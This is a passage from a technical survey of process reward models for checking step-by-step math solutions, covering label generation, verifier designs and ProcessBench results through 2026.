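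The search is more fragile than testing every step. If one rollout from the end of step 12 happens to repair the error, the search moves on to steps 13 to 16 and never returns to step 11.

OmegaPRM also keeps its rollouts in a tree, so that it can search a failed rollout for its own first error without starting again from the question. It prefers failures that should have been avoidable. Each failed rollout *r* from a partial solution *s* gets the score

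$$Q(s,r)=0.5^{\,1-c(s)}\times 0.9^{\,\text{length}(r)/500}$$

where *c*(*s*) is the success rate from *s* and the length is in tokens. A 500-token failure scores 0.76 if 75% of rollouts from the same point succeeded, and 0.54 if only 25% did. A further term favours parts of the tree that the search has rarely visited.

With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues got 15 million labels from OmegaPRM and 200,000 from testing every step, a 75-fold difference. Binary search reduces the work on a 16-step solution only by a factor of four, so most of the gain must come from reusing rollouts.

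Others have reduced computation by smaller amounts by adapting the search to the problem. Sun and colleagues found that first errors tend to come early in hard problems and late in easy ones, so they choose where to start the search based on difficulty. They also use more rollouts on hard problems. Together, these changes cut computation by 64% compared with checking steps in sequence. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) starts with six rollouts per step and adds more, up to 32, only while the estimate remains uncertain.

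### Which labels teach a model to find errors?

Wang et al. and Luo et al. both reported that PRMs trained on their automatic labels beat PRMs trained on PRM800K. This may be partly because PRM800K contains GPT-4's solutions, while the PRMs had to judge solutions from other models. But both teams measured success by whether the PRM helped choose correct final answers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well PRMs find errors. Besides the PRMs trained on their own Monte Carlo labels and on human labels, they trained one on the Math-Shepherd data and one on labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model used as a judge. They told the judge to check each paragraph of a solution in turn, recalculating where necessary, and to stop at the first error it found and explain it. The first-error F1 scores below come from ProcessBench. Its easiest part is GSM8K, and its hardest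 is Omni-MATH, which has olympiad problems.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | F1, average | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

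The best-of-8 scores differ by at most 1.6 points, but the F1 for human labels is nearly twice that for the Math-Shepherd data. Human labels did best with the fewest samples. They covered only MATH problems but helped most on the harder olympiad problems.

The comparison between the judge's labels and the new rollout labels is the clearest because both sets cover the same solutions. The judge's 6.4-point advantage must therefore come from the labels. The human labels came with different problems and solutions, so some of their advantage could have other causes.

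Rollout labels gave the best result on GSM8K but fell behind as problems became harder, as one would expect if the labels measure the chance of success. On easy problems, a completer usually succeeds after a sound step, so success is a reasonable sign of correctness. On Omni-MATH, the completer often fails whether or not the step is sound. The PRM trained on the new rollout data accepted only 54% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. The rollout-trained PRM had probably learned to treat difficulty as error.

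Kamoi and colleagues object that labelling steps with a stronger model as judge only passes on what that model can already do. The PRM would then also miss the errors that the judge misses.

### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues combined rollouts with the judge in a procedure they call consensus filtering. They kept a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 samples met this condition. A PRM trained on these samples found errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

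This works because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. A rollout may recover by luck from a false step that the judge can still catch, and the judge may overlook an error that makes every rollout fail. Filtering can't remove labels that both methods get wrong in the same way, and it probably discards the solutions that are harder to label. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on a larger filtered set reached an average F1 of 73.5, compared with 56.5 from human labels.

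The researchers also varied the rollout success rate that a step had to exceed to be labeled correct. Results got worse as they raised this threshold from 0 to 7/8, so they recommend calling a step correct if any rollout succeeds, despite the false positives this allows. Higher thresholds may do worse because they reject many sound steps in hard problems. Sun and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it applies to a ratio that already accounts for the problem's difficulty.

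Researchers disagree more clearly about soft labels. On a small test set of steps, Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. They argue that a step is either correct or not, so giving a sound step a label of 0.375 trains the PRM to underrate it. Soft labels may still be better for unfiltered data, since they at least distinguish a step with one lucky success from a step with eight.

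### Labels after the first error

Stopping at the first error made sense when a mistake usually ruined the rest of a solution. Newer reasoning models write much longer working, in which they often notice a mistake and go back. Yang and colleagues proposed two rules for labelling what comes after an error:

- *Error propagation*: a step that builds on an earlier mistake, without correcting it or trying something new, is incorrect.
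- *Error cessation*: a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach without errors, is correct.

In the fence problem, suppose the model writes "the gardener needs 8 posts" and then "8 posts cost 48 dollars". The second line is incorrect by propagation, although its multiplication is right. If the second line is instead "there is a post at each end, so the fence needs 9", it is correct, and so are any sound lines that follow from it.

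To see whether existing PRMs could handle self-correction, the researchers tested them on two sets of solutions with right answers. One set had no errors, while the other had errors that the model later fixed. The best PRM, from Zhang and colleagues, accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. Acceptance fell from 93% to 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B and from 79% to 27% for a PRM trained by the Math-Shepherd method. Some of this fall reflects a difference in rules, since a PRM that flags a real error is doing what it was trained to do. But the fall would be a serious problem for anyone who uses such a PRM to choose among long solutions.

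Rollouts are especially poor at labelling this kind of reasoning because a model that often corrects itself can reach the right answer from many false steps. Yang and colleagues therefore had a reasoning model judge steps by their rules, and trained a PRM on the resulting 1.7 million samples. On steps from 800 solutions, their PRM classified individual steps with an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best existing PRM. The result is encouraging, but the older PRMs were at a disadvantage on later steps because they had been trained only up to the first error.

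### Labels without reference answers

Rollouts only work on problems whose answer is already known. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, removed this requirement by using a language model, Qwen3-32B, as a judge. They collected eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. The model checked every solution 16 times without seeing the answer, and the majority verdict on each step became its label.

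| How the judge labelled the steps | First-error F1 of the resulting PRM |
|---|---|
| One reading, no answer | 63.9 |
| With the reference answer | 66.4 |
| Vote over 16 readings, no answer | 67.5 |

Rahman and colleagues say the reference answer didn't help more because it distracts the judge, which tends to approve flawed steps when the final answer is right and reject sound steps when the final answer is wrong. However, the lead over the reference answer is only 1.1 points, and they didn't test a vote among judges that could see the answer.

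The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without looking at the automatic labels. The vote matched their labels on 89% of steps, and a single reading matched on 76%. If each reading had an independent 76% chance of being right on every step, a vote over 16 would be right about 98% of the time. The observed 89% suggests that the readings often share mistakes, which more voting can't remove, although some of the disagreement may come from the human labels.

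With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the same size as the PRM, voting raised the F1 from 61.8 to 65.1, so the result doesn't depend entirely on having a larger judge.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also uses neither step labels nor reference answers, and reports results competitive with PRMs trained on expert labels. It found that a PRM can be useful for choosing answers or training models even when it doesn't locate errors perfectly. Other methods use reference answers but no separate step labels. *SPRM* (2026) estimates how much each step contributed to the outcome, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge without directly supervising its verdicts on steps.

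### Labels from formal tools

For reasoning written in a formal language, software can settle whether a step is valid. Kamoi and colleagues built a system called FoVer on this idea. They give an example with three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. The task is to decide whether C follows, and a model writes two steps:

1. A implies B, and A is true, so B is true.
2. B is true, and A implies B, so C is true.

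To test a step, the tool looks for a case in which everything the step relies on is true but its conclusion is false. In logical notation, where ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and", the two tests are:

$$\text{Step 1: } (\neg A \lor B)\land A\land \neg B \qquad\qquad \text{Step 2: } B\land(\neg A\lor B)\land\neg C$$

No assignment of truth values satisfies the first formula, so step 1 is valid. The second formula is satisfied when B is true and C is false, so step 2 is invalid. Step 2 should have cited "B implies C" instead of the premise it used.

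C does follow from the original premises, so the model's final answer is right. Rollouts from step 2 would probably reach the same answer, so the step would get the label "correct". The formal tool finds the error because it checks whether the conclusion follows from the reasons given.

The researchers used two such tools to label 40,000 steps written by small language models, half of them wrong. Z3, an automatic solver, checked logic puzzles, and Isabelle, a proof assistant, checked formal proofs of answers to grade-school word problems. The researchers then trained two models on these labels and tested them on ordinary mathematical writing in ProcessBench. They measured how often a model scored a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% by guessing. This rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

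Training on formal logic therefore helped with reasoning in plain language, even on olympiad problems far harder than those in the training data. But the baseline was the same models with no PRM training, so part of the gain may come just from practice at labelling steps. When the PRMs chose among seven solutions to each mathematics problem, average accuracy rose by less than two points.

Formal labels are exact only about whether a step follows from its premises. For the word problems, the premises are a translation of the original text, and Isabelle can't check that the translation is faithful. If the translation wrongly stated that a fence has as many posts as gaps, "the gardener needs 8 posts" would be a valid step.

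## How does a model judge a step?

Process reward models (PRMs) trained on the same step labels can differ greatly in what they take as input, what they produce for each step and how training corrects them. These differences affect how much compute a PRM needs and how easily a person can see why it marked a step wrong.

### A probability for each step

The oldest design is the scoring PRM, also called a discriminative PRM. It is a language model whose output layer gives a number instead of the next word. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score for step *t* as

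$$r_t=\sigma\big(f_\theta(x,s_{1:t})\big)$$

Here *x* is the problem, $s_{1:t}$ is the solution up to step *t*, $f_\theta$ is the network's raw output and σ converts that output to a probability between 0 and 1. The model reads the solution once, from left to right, and gives a probability at the end of each step. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss:

$$L=-\sum_t\big[y_t\log r_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\big]$$

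The label $y_t$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. In the fence problem, step 2 gives the gardener 8 posts when the fence needs 9, so its label is 0. The PRM's loss on this step is about 0.11 if it scores the step at 0.10 and about 2.30 if it scores the step at 0.90, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

A scoring PRM takes little computation to run, but it spends about as much on a simple subtraction as on a difficult inequality, and it gives no reason for its score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, add that reward models, especially scoring ones, can lose a lot of accuracy when the subject, difficulty or even format of the solutions changes.

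### Writing an analysis first

A generative verifier writes out its reasoning about a step before giving a verdict. In the notation above, it first samples an analysis $v_t$ and then takes the probability that its next word is "Yes":

$$v_t\sim p(\cdot\mid x,s_{1:t},v_{1:t-1}),\qquad r_t=p(\text{Yes}\mid x,s_{1:t},v_{1:t})$$

Training uses ordinary next-word prediction on example analyses that end in verdicts. To get these analyses, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, check solutions from the human-labelled PRM800K dataset. They kept 1,000 analyses, covering about 8,000 step labels, that were not too long and whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. Fine-tuning their largest ThinkPRM verifier took four and a half hours on one graphics processor.

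In one problem that ThinkPRM checks, a unit cube is cut from a corner of a 4 × 2 × 2 block. According to the solution, the cut removes three faces and exposes three new ones, so the surface area stays at 40. ThinkPRM's output first raises a doubt about this step, then describes the cut, counts the faces removed and exposed, and accepts the step. A reader can follow this reasoning and disagree with it, whereas a score of 0.97 gives no reasoning to examine.

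Reasoning models can also judge steps without fine-tuning, but Khalifa and colleagues found them unreliable. Changing a few words of the instructions could move the F1 score by 3 or 4 points. Some models tried to solve the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of space. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained over 70 points from fine-tuning on a thousand examples. So few examples can hardly teach that much mathematics, so most of the gain probably came from learning to finish the check and report a verdict in the right format.

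ThinkPRM outperformed a scoring PRM at finding errors by up to 8 F1 points. Both used the same 14-billion-parameter base model, and the scoring PRM was trained on all 712,000 labels in the dataset. ThinkPRM used fewer labels, but its training examples also contained a larger model's reasoning, so the label counts understate how much supervision it received.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, added computer code to the analysis. Their verifier explains what it thinks of a step, writes a short program to test it, runs the program and reads the result before answering. The training examples came from 7,500 MATH problems. QwQ-32B, a later version of the same reasoning model, wrote the analyses and code, and the researchers discarded about 51% of the data because its verdicts disagreed with labels from rollouts. That left 23,000 examples. They then trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter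 model with different parts of the data:

| What the verifier writes before its verdict | First-error F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Code, which it runs | 69.6 |
| An analysis in words | 78.8 |
| An analysis and code, which it runs | 80.5 |

The last three figures come from averaging eight checks of each step. Most of the improvement comes from the analysis in words, and code adds less than two points. This may be because many errors in mathematical solutions are errors of reasoning, which a short calculation can't easily expose.

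### Spending more computation on a verdict

A generative verifier can check a step several times and average the results. With eight checks instead of one, Zhao and colleagues raised their 7-billion-parameter model's F1 from 75.2 to 80.5, with larger gains on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones. A verifier can also make a single check longer. Khalifa and colleagues did this by adding a phrase such as "Let's verify again" to the end of an analysis, so that the model reconsidered it. For the same number of tokens, the two methods worked about equally well, though separate checks were slightly better in some cases.

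Khalifa and colleagues also describe two weaknesses of the design. The first is that the probability of "Yes" tends to be close to 0 or 1, because the model has already reached a verdict in its reasoning. This makes it hard to rank two solutions that both seem correct. Averaging over several verdicts should help, since six approvals out of eight give a score near 0.75. The second weakness is that once a verifier has marked one step wrong, it becomes more likely to mark the following steps wrong.

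### A step reward from two models' probabilities

An implicit PRM needs neither step labels nor written analyses. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start with two copies of a language model. They leave one copy, the reference model, unchanged and train the other to tell right answers from wrong ones. The score of a complete solution *y* is

$$r_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

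where $\pi_\theta(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to the solution's text, and β is a scaling constant, set to 0.05 in their experiments. Training raises this score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the parts, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step:

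$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the trained model assigns "the gardener needs 8 posts" one hundredth of the probability that the reference model does, the step's reward is 0.05 × log(1/100), or about −0.23.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these rewards, $q_t$, has a meaning of its own:

$$q_t=\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid y_{\le t})}\big[e^{\,r_\theta(y)/\beta}\big]$$

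The right-hand side is a kind of average score over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. A very large β makes it the ordinary average, like a soft label from rollouts. A β near zero makes it the best score any continuation could reach, like a hard label. The implicit PRM therefore estimates what rollouts measure without generating any rollouts. In the researchers' comparison, collecting data and training by the Math-Shepherd method took 38.8 times as much computation as doing so for the implicit PRM.

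The formula assumes only that the solution's score has the log-ratio form. It follows from how language models assign probabilities, so it holds for any two of them, including badly trained ones. It shows that the step rewards are consistent with the score the model has learned, but not that this score reflects sound reasoning. The step rewards also have the same main problem as rollouts, since a false step that often leads to the right answer will get a good reward.

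Scoring with two models takes more compute. When a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions and a much smaller implicit PRM scored them, adding the second scoring model raised total compute only from 111% to 122% of the compute used to write them. With a 7-billion-parameter writer, the total rose from 201% to 302%. Yuan and colleagues found that they could sometimes leave out the reference model when scoring, with little or no loss of accuracy. In a later method called PRIME, some of the same researchers kept training an implicit PRM alongside the solver.

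### Rewarding only the overall verdict

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) combines written analysis with outcome labels, in a method called TIPS. The model reads a problem and a complete solution. It writes out its reasoning, then a label for every step, then a verdict on the final answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the step labels do not affect it.

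Training uses GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so the reasoning and the step labels receive the same advantage as the verdict. If checking steps carefully tends to produce correct verdicts, training makes careful checking more common.

RL Tango (2025) is a precursor to this idea. According to a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues, it trains a solver and a generative step checker together and rewards both based on outcomes.

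#### The information bound

Fan and colleagues give a lower bound on how much the model's reasoning reveals about the steps:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

*Z* is the written reasoning, *Y* the true step labels and *D* the true verdict. *R* is the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it writes anything. The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning adds about the step labels. The three terms on the right are:

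- *Difficulty of verification*, H(D | R): how uncertain the verdict is before the model starts to reason. It can be at most 1 bit, when right and wrong are equally likely.
- *Outcome error*, H_b(P_e): the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate $P_e$. It is 0 if the verdicts are always right and 1 bit if they are right half the time.
- *Looseness between steps and outcome*, H(D | Y, R): how uncertain the verdict would still be to someone who knew which steps were correct.

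If these terms are 0.9, 0.29 (for an error rate of 5%) and 0.1, the reasoning must contain at least 0.51 bits of information about the steps. With an error rate of 20%, the second term rises to 0.72 and the lower bound falls to 0.08 bits.

The proof has two parts. If the model can't predict the verdict before reasoning but usually gets it right afterward, the reasoning must contain information about the verdict. If the step labels nearly determine the verdict, most of that information must also be about those labels.

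The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for a step checker. A verdict has only two values, so the bound cannot exceed 1 bit, whereas finding the first error in a ten-step solution can take about 3.5 bits (ten possible positions, or no error). A model could satisfy the bound by detecting that a solution contains a mistake without locating it. The theorem helps explain why TIPS can work, but only experiments can show that TIPS locates errors.

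#### When it should fail

The bound predicts three kinds of failure. The model may be able to guess the verdict from some superficial feature without checking the steps. Training may fail to make the verdicts accurate. The steps may also be weak evidence of the outcome. Fan and colleagues found signs of this third problem in tasks where a model uses tools, such as web search. Such a task can fail because the model omitted a necessary action, even if no action it took was clearly wrong. On these tasks, TIPS improved the accuracy of finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, compared with F1 gains of 13.9 and 24.9 in mathematics for two of the same models.

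Solutions like the one to the fence problem are another case of looseness. The fence solution's answer of 44 dollars is right, so a checker that notices the missing post and concludes that the answer is wrong gets no reward, while one that notices nothing gets full reward. The checker can still mark step 2 wrong and the answer right, but it gets no extra reward for doing so. TIPS is therefore least suited to catching trace errors.

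The researchers add a fourth kind of failure, which the bound does not include: a model may be too weak to write useful checks. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its verdicts improved quickly, but its step labels improved at first and then got worse. It had apparently learned to detect that a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version of the model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both and kept those gains.

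#### The evidence for TIPS

The training set for mathematics had only 3,200 solutions to MATH problems, labelled by outcome. Fan and colleagues also retrained two older methods, the implicit PRM and AutoPSV, on outcome labels with the same base model. AutoPSV trains a model to predict success from a partial solution and labels steps by how the model's confidence changes.

| Method, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Training solutions | First-error F1 |
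|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM | 3,200 | 26.7 |
| Implicit PRM | 197,000 | 41.5 |
| AutoPSV | 3,200 | 28.6 |
| AutoPSV | 197,000 | 45.3 |
| Written judgement, no training | 0 | 63.8 |
| TIPS | 3,200 | 77.7 |

TIPS did far better than both older methods, with a training set about one-sixtieth the size of their larger one. Much of that lead comes simply from having the model write an analysis, since it already scored 63.8 before TIPS training, which added 13.9 points. Training helped the version of the model that reasons at length before answering even more, raising its score from 60.3 to 85.2.

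In another control, the model had to give its labels and verdict without reasoning. Training improved its F1 by only 0.7 points and made its verdicts less accurate. Its answers hardly varied between attempts, so GRPO had little to compare.

TIPS greatly improved the model's checking but left it no better at solving problems from two competitions, which suggests that the gain in checking did not come from being better at mathematics overall. A control experiment gives weaker evidence for this. The researchers trained the same model to solve problems, and its F1 for finding errors was 62.8, slightly below where it started. But this training barely improved its solving, as accuracy rose by 2.5 points on one competition and fell by 3.1 on the other.

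The result is surprising given an earlier experiment by Khalifa and colleagues. They selected training analyses by whether the verdict on the last step matched the correctness of the answer, ignoring the other step labels. This verifier did much worse than one trained on analyses that matched every step label, even though it had almost twice as many examples. One likely reason for the difference is that the earlier verifier learned only by imitation, so it copied analyses that had reached the right verdict by luck, while TIPS also makes the reasoning behind wrong verdicts less likely. The earlier verifier also had only 1.5 billion parameters, and no one has tested these explanations separately.

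### When the beginning of a solution is not enough

Many PRMs judge a step from its prefix, meaning the problem and the solution up to that step. This is unavoidable when a PRM guides a solution that is still being written, but when the solution is complete, ignoring the later steps can lead to misjudgments. For example, a solver may write "try 8 posts", count the ends of the fence and change the number to 9. Someone who reads only the first line may take it for an error, but the next line shows that it was a trial. Later steps can also expose a real mistake, for example by contradicting an earlier result. But they can't make a false equation true, so they matter most for tentative or ambiguous steps.

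Conditional reward modeling keeps the prefix but changes what the score means. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a scoring model to predict *h*(*t*), the probability that a solution goes wrong at step *t* if it has not gone wrong before. "Going wrong" here means reaching a point from which the solution can no longer get the right answer. The probability of still being on course after step *t*, and the reward for the step, are

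$$S(t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big),\qquad r_t=\log\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

Suppose the fence solution had multiplied correctly and reached the wrong answer of 38 dollars. With invented values of *h*, the scores might be:

| Step | h(t) | S(t) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 8 gaps | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| 2. The gardener needs 8 posts | 0.60 | 0.39 | −0.92 |
| 3. 8 posts cost 48 dollars | 0.03 | 0.38 | −0.03 |
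| 4. The bill is 38 dollars | 0.02 | 0.37 | −0.02 |

The method assigns nearly all the blame to step 2 and doesn't penalise the later steps again for its mistake. Lightman and colleagues also multiplied step scores to rate a solution, but only after training, whereas here the product is part of the loss. Training raises the final *S* for a solution with a right answer. For one with a wrong answer, it lowers the final *S* and raises the probability that the first error is at the labelled step.

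The model needed the position labels to judge solutions well. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues removed the part of the loss that used these labels and had the model choose among 128 solutions to each MATH problem, it was right 38.2% of the time, less often than a majority vote. Using the position labels for a tenth of the data raised this to 47.6%, and using all of them raised it to 56.6%. Together with the results for TIPS, this suggests that outcome labels alone teach a model to locate errors only if it also reasons in words.

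Conditional reward modeling does not help with trace errors. By its definition, the original fence solution never goes wrong because it reaches 44 dollars. Training would therefore teach the model to approve all four steps.

A more direct response is to let the verifier read the whole solution. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives its verifier the problem, the earlier steps with the verifier's verdicts on them, the current step and all the later steps. The verifier then checks in writing whether the step agrees with what came before, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it is valid in itself and whether it serves the original question. A scoring PRM can also use later steps. BiPRM, which Zheng and colleagues describe in their survey, does this by adding a second reading from right to left.

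GPRM's F1 on ProcessBench fell from 72.3 to 56.3 without the later steps, and to 61.1 without its earlier verdicts. These large drops don't show that a verifier needs the later steps to do well. In the same paper, GenPRM, which reads only the solution up to the step being judged, scored 74.3, the same as GPRM after its final stage of training, although GenPRM is larger (7 billion parameters against 4 billion).

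GPRM's training may also allow a shortcut. The labels in PRM800K stop at the first error, so the researchers had another model finish each faulty solution and kept only the completions with wrong answers. A verifier could learn to flag a step because the final answer is wrong, without finding an error in the step itself.

Reading ahead used only about 9.6% more tokens when the solution already existed. It used 71.7% more when the verifier guided a solver one step at a time, because the solver had to extend every candidate step to a full solution before the verifier could judge it.

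### Cost, readability and data

| Design | Training data | Work for each verdict | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring PRM | A label for every step | One reading | A probability per step |
| ThinkPRM | 8,000 step labels and a larger model's analyses | Usually 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of analysis per solution | An analysis and a label per step |
| GenPRM | 23,000 examples with step labels, analyses and code | An analysis per step, and running code | An analysis, code and a label per step |
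| Implicit PRM | Outcome labels for eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems | One reading by each of two models | A reward per step |
| TIPS | Outcome labels for 3,200 solutions | About 1,800 tokens per solution | An analysis and a label per step |
| Conditional reward model | Outcome labels and the position of the first error | One reading | A probability per step |
| GPRM | Step labels and a larger model's analyses | A four-part analysis per step | Four checks and a label per step |

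Liu and colleagues conclude that generative models usually judge better than scoring models but need more computation to run and are harder to train, so scoring models suit people with little computing power. The difference in computation matters most when a PRM has to score thousands of candidate solutions. For someone who wants to know what is wrong with one solution, an explanation is worth generating a few thousand tokens.

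Generative verifiers seem to need fewer labels because they start from models that can already reason about mathematics. They can also be trained without human labels or reference answers, as Rahman and colleagues did using about 63,000 written checks.

A model can judge a step correctly but explain its judgment incorrectly. Two annotators with PhD-level training examined TIPS's feedback on 60 solutions from ProcessBench. The model found the first error in 47 but explained it correctly in only 38.

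## How well do models find the first wrong step?

The best-known test of this skill is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. Experts marked the first wrong step, if any, in each solution. A model reads a problem and a solution with numbered steps, then must return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is right.

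| Source of the problems | Level | Solutions | Solutions with an error | Right answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 400 | 207 | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
| MATH | Competition | 1,000 | 594 | 94 of 500 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 1,000 | 661 | 161 of 500 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 1,000 | 759 | 259 of 500 (51.8%) |

In one case, the problem asks for a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. Steps 0 and 1 of the solution correctly give cosine's period as 360° and subtract 360 from 568 to get 208. Step 2 equates cos θ with cos(180° − θ), but these have opposite signs. This is the first wrong step, so the model should return 2. The next step validly replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°, but it builds on the false step and leads away from the right answer, 152. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, found the error by trying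 θ = 30°.

### How the experts labelled the solutions

Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Some put a paragraph break after nearly every line and others hardly used any, so the researchers had a language model redo the breaks without changing the content. They then chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an examination, but they still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators labelled each solution, and the researchers added a fourth and a fifth when needed until three agreed. They discarded the solutions on which no three annotators agreed, which were about 30% of the total.

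The first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the error-free GSM8K solutions but on only 47.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with errors. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may still be wrong, especially on olympiad problems, and that they may have removed some of the hardest cases by discarding solutions. A model would therefore have to match some doubtful labels to get a perfect score on Omni-MATH.

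### How the score works

First-error F1 combines two accuracies. Let *a* be the share of faulty solutions in which the model returns exactly the right step, and *b* the share of sound solutions for which it returns −1. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. On Omni-MATH, the process reward model (PRM) that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data accepted 95.0% of the sound solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors, so its score was

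$$F_1=\frac{2\times 4.0\times 95.0}{4.0+95.0}\approx 7.7$$

The ordinary average would be 49.5, which would overstate the ability of a checker that approves nearly everything. A checker that always returned −1 would get an F1 of 0.

A model with the opposite fault, rejecting too many sound solutions, can score higher. EurusPRM-Stage2, an implicit PRM, located 23.1% of the Omni-MATH errors in the same paper but accepted only 19.1% of the sound solutions. Its F1 was 20.9, nearly three times as high, but a model that rejects four sound solutions in five would be useless to a teacher. Both accuracies are therefore worth checking alongside the F1.

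A model's overall score is the average of its F1 scores on the four sets of problems. GSM8K counts as much as each of the others, though it has fewer than half as many solutions.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

When Zheng and colleagues published the benchmark in December 2024, the best PRM from another group scored 42.1. Their own PRM, trained on human labels, scored 56.5. General models did better when told to check each paragraph. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9. In January 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Zhang and colleagues trained using their consensus filtering, narrowed the gap. In September 2026, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* compared these models with newer ones and with verifiers trained by TIPS.

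| Model | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Scoring PRM | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Scoring PRM | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | General | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | General, reasoning | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Scoring PRM | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| GenPRM-32B | Generative verifier | 83.1 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
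| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Scoring PRM | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | General | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | General, reasoning | not reported | not reported | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | Generative verifier | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | General, reasoning | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The 2024 model o1-mini surprisingly beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but this is weak evidence that checking has got worse. The o1-mini scores match those in the 2024 paper on all four sets, so they probably come from that paper and not from a new run with the same instructions. The 2026 paper doesn't state how much reasoning it allowed GPT-5.4 and Claude, and "Instruct" suggests a version that answers without reasoning at length. Both might score higher with more reasoning, and newer models might also score higher.

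A model's score can depend as much on how researchers run it as on the model itself. QwQ-32B-Preview's 71.5 comes from a majority vote over eight attempts. When it made one attempt, always choosing the most probable next word, its scores on the four sets averaged 49.1. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, the difference was less than three points. The o1-mini score comes from a single attempt, so voting can't explain its lead.

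These results give little reason to use a large scoring PRM just to find errors, unless its low running cost matters. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking was not trained as a checker, yet it scored two points higher than the 72-billion-parameter PRM.

Training a model to check is still worthwhile, especially for small models. With TIPS, a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a much larger model from the same family. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trained a PRM without step labels that beat a prompted language model by 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench. So the evidence favours models that reason before giving a verdict, with or without special training, over models that only produce a number.

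### Right answers with wrong reasoning

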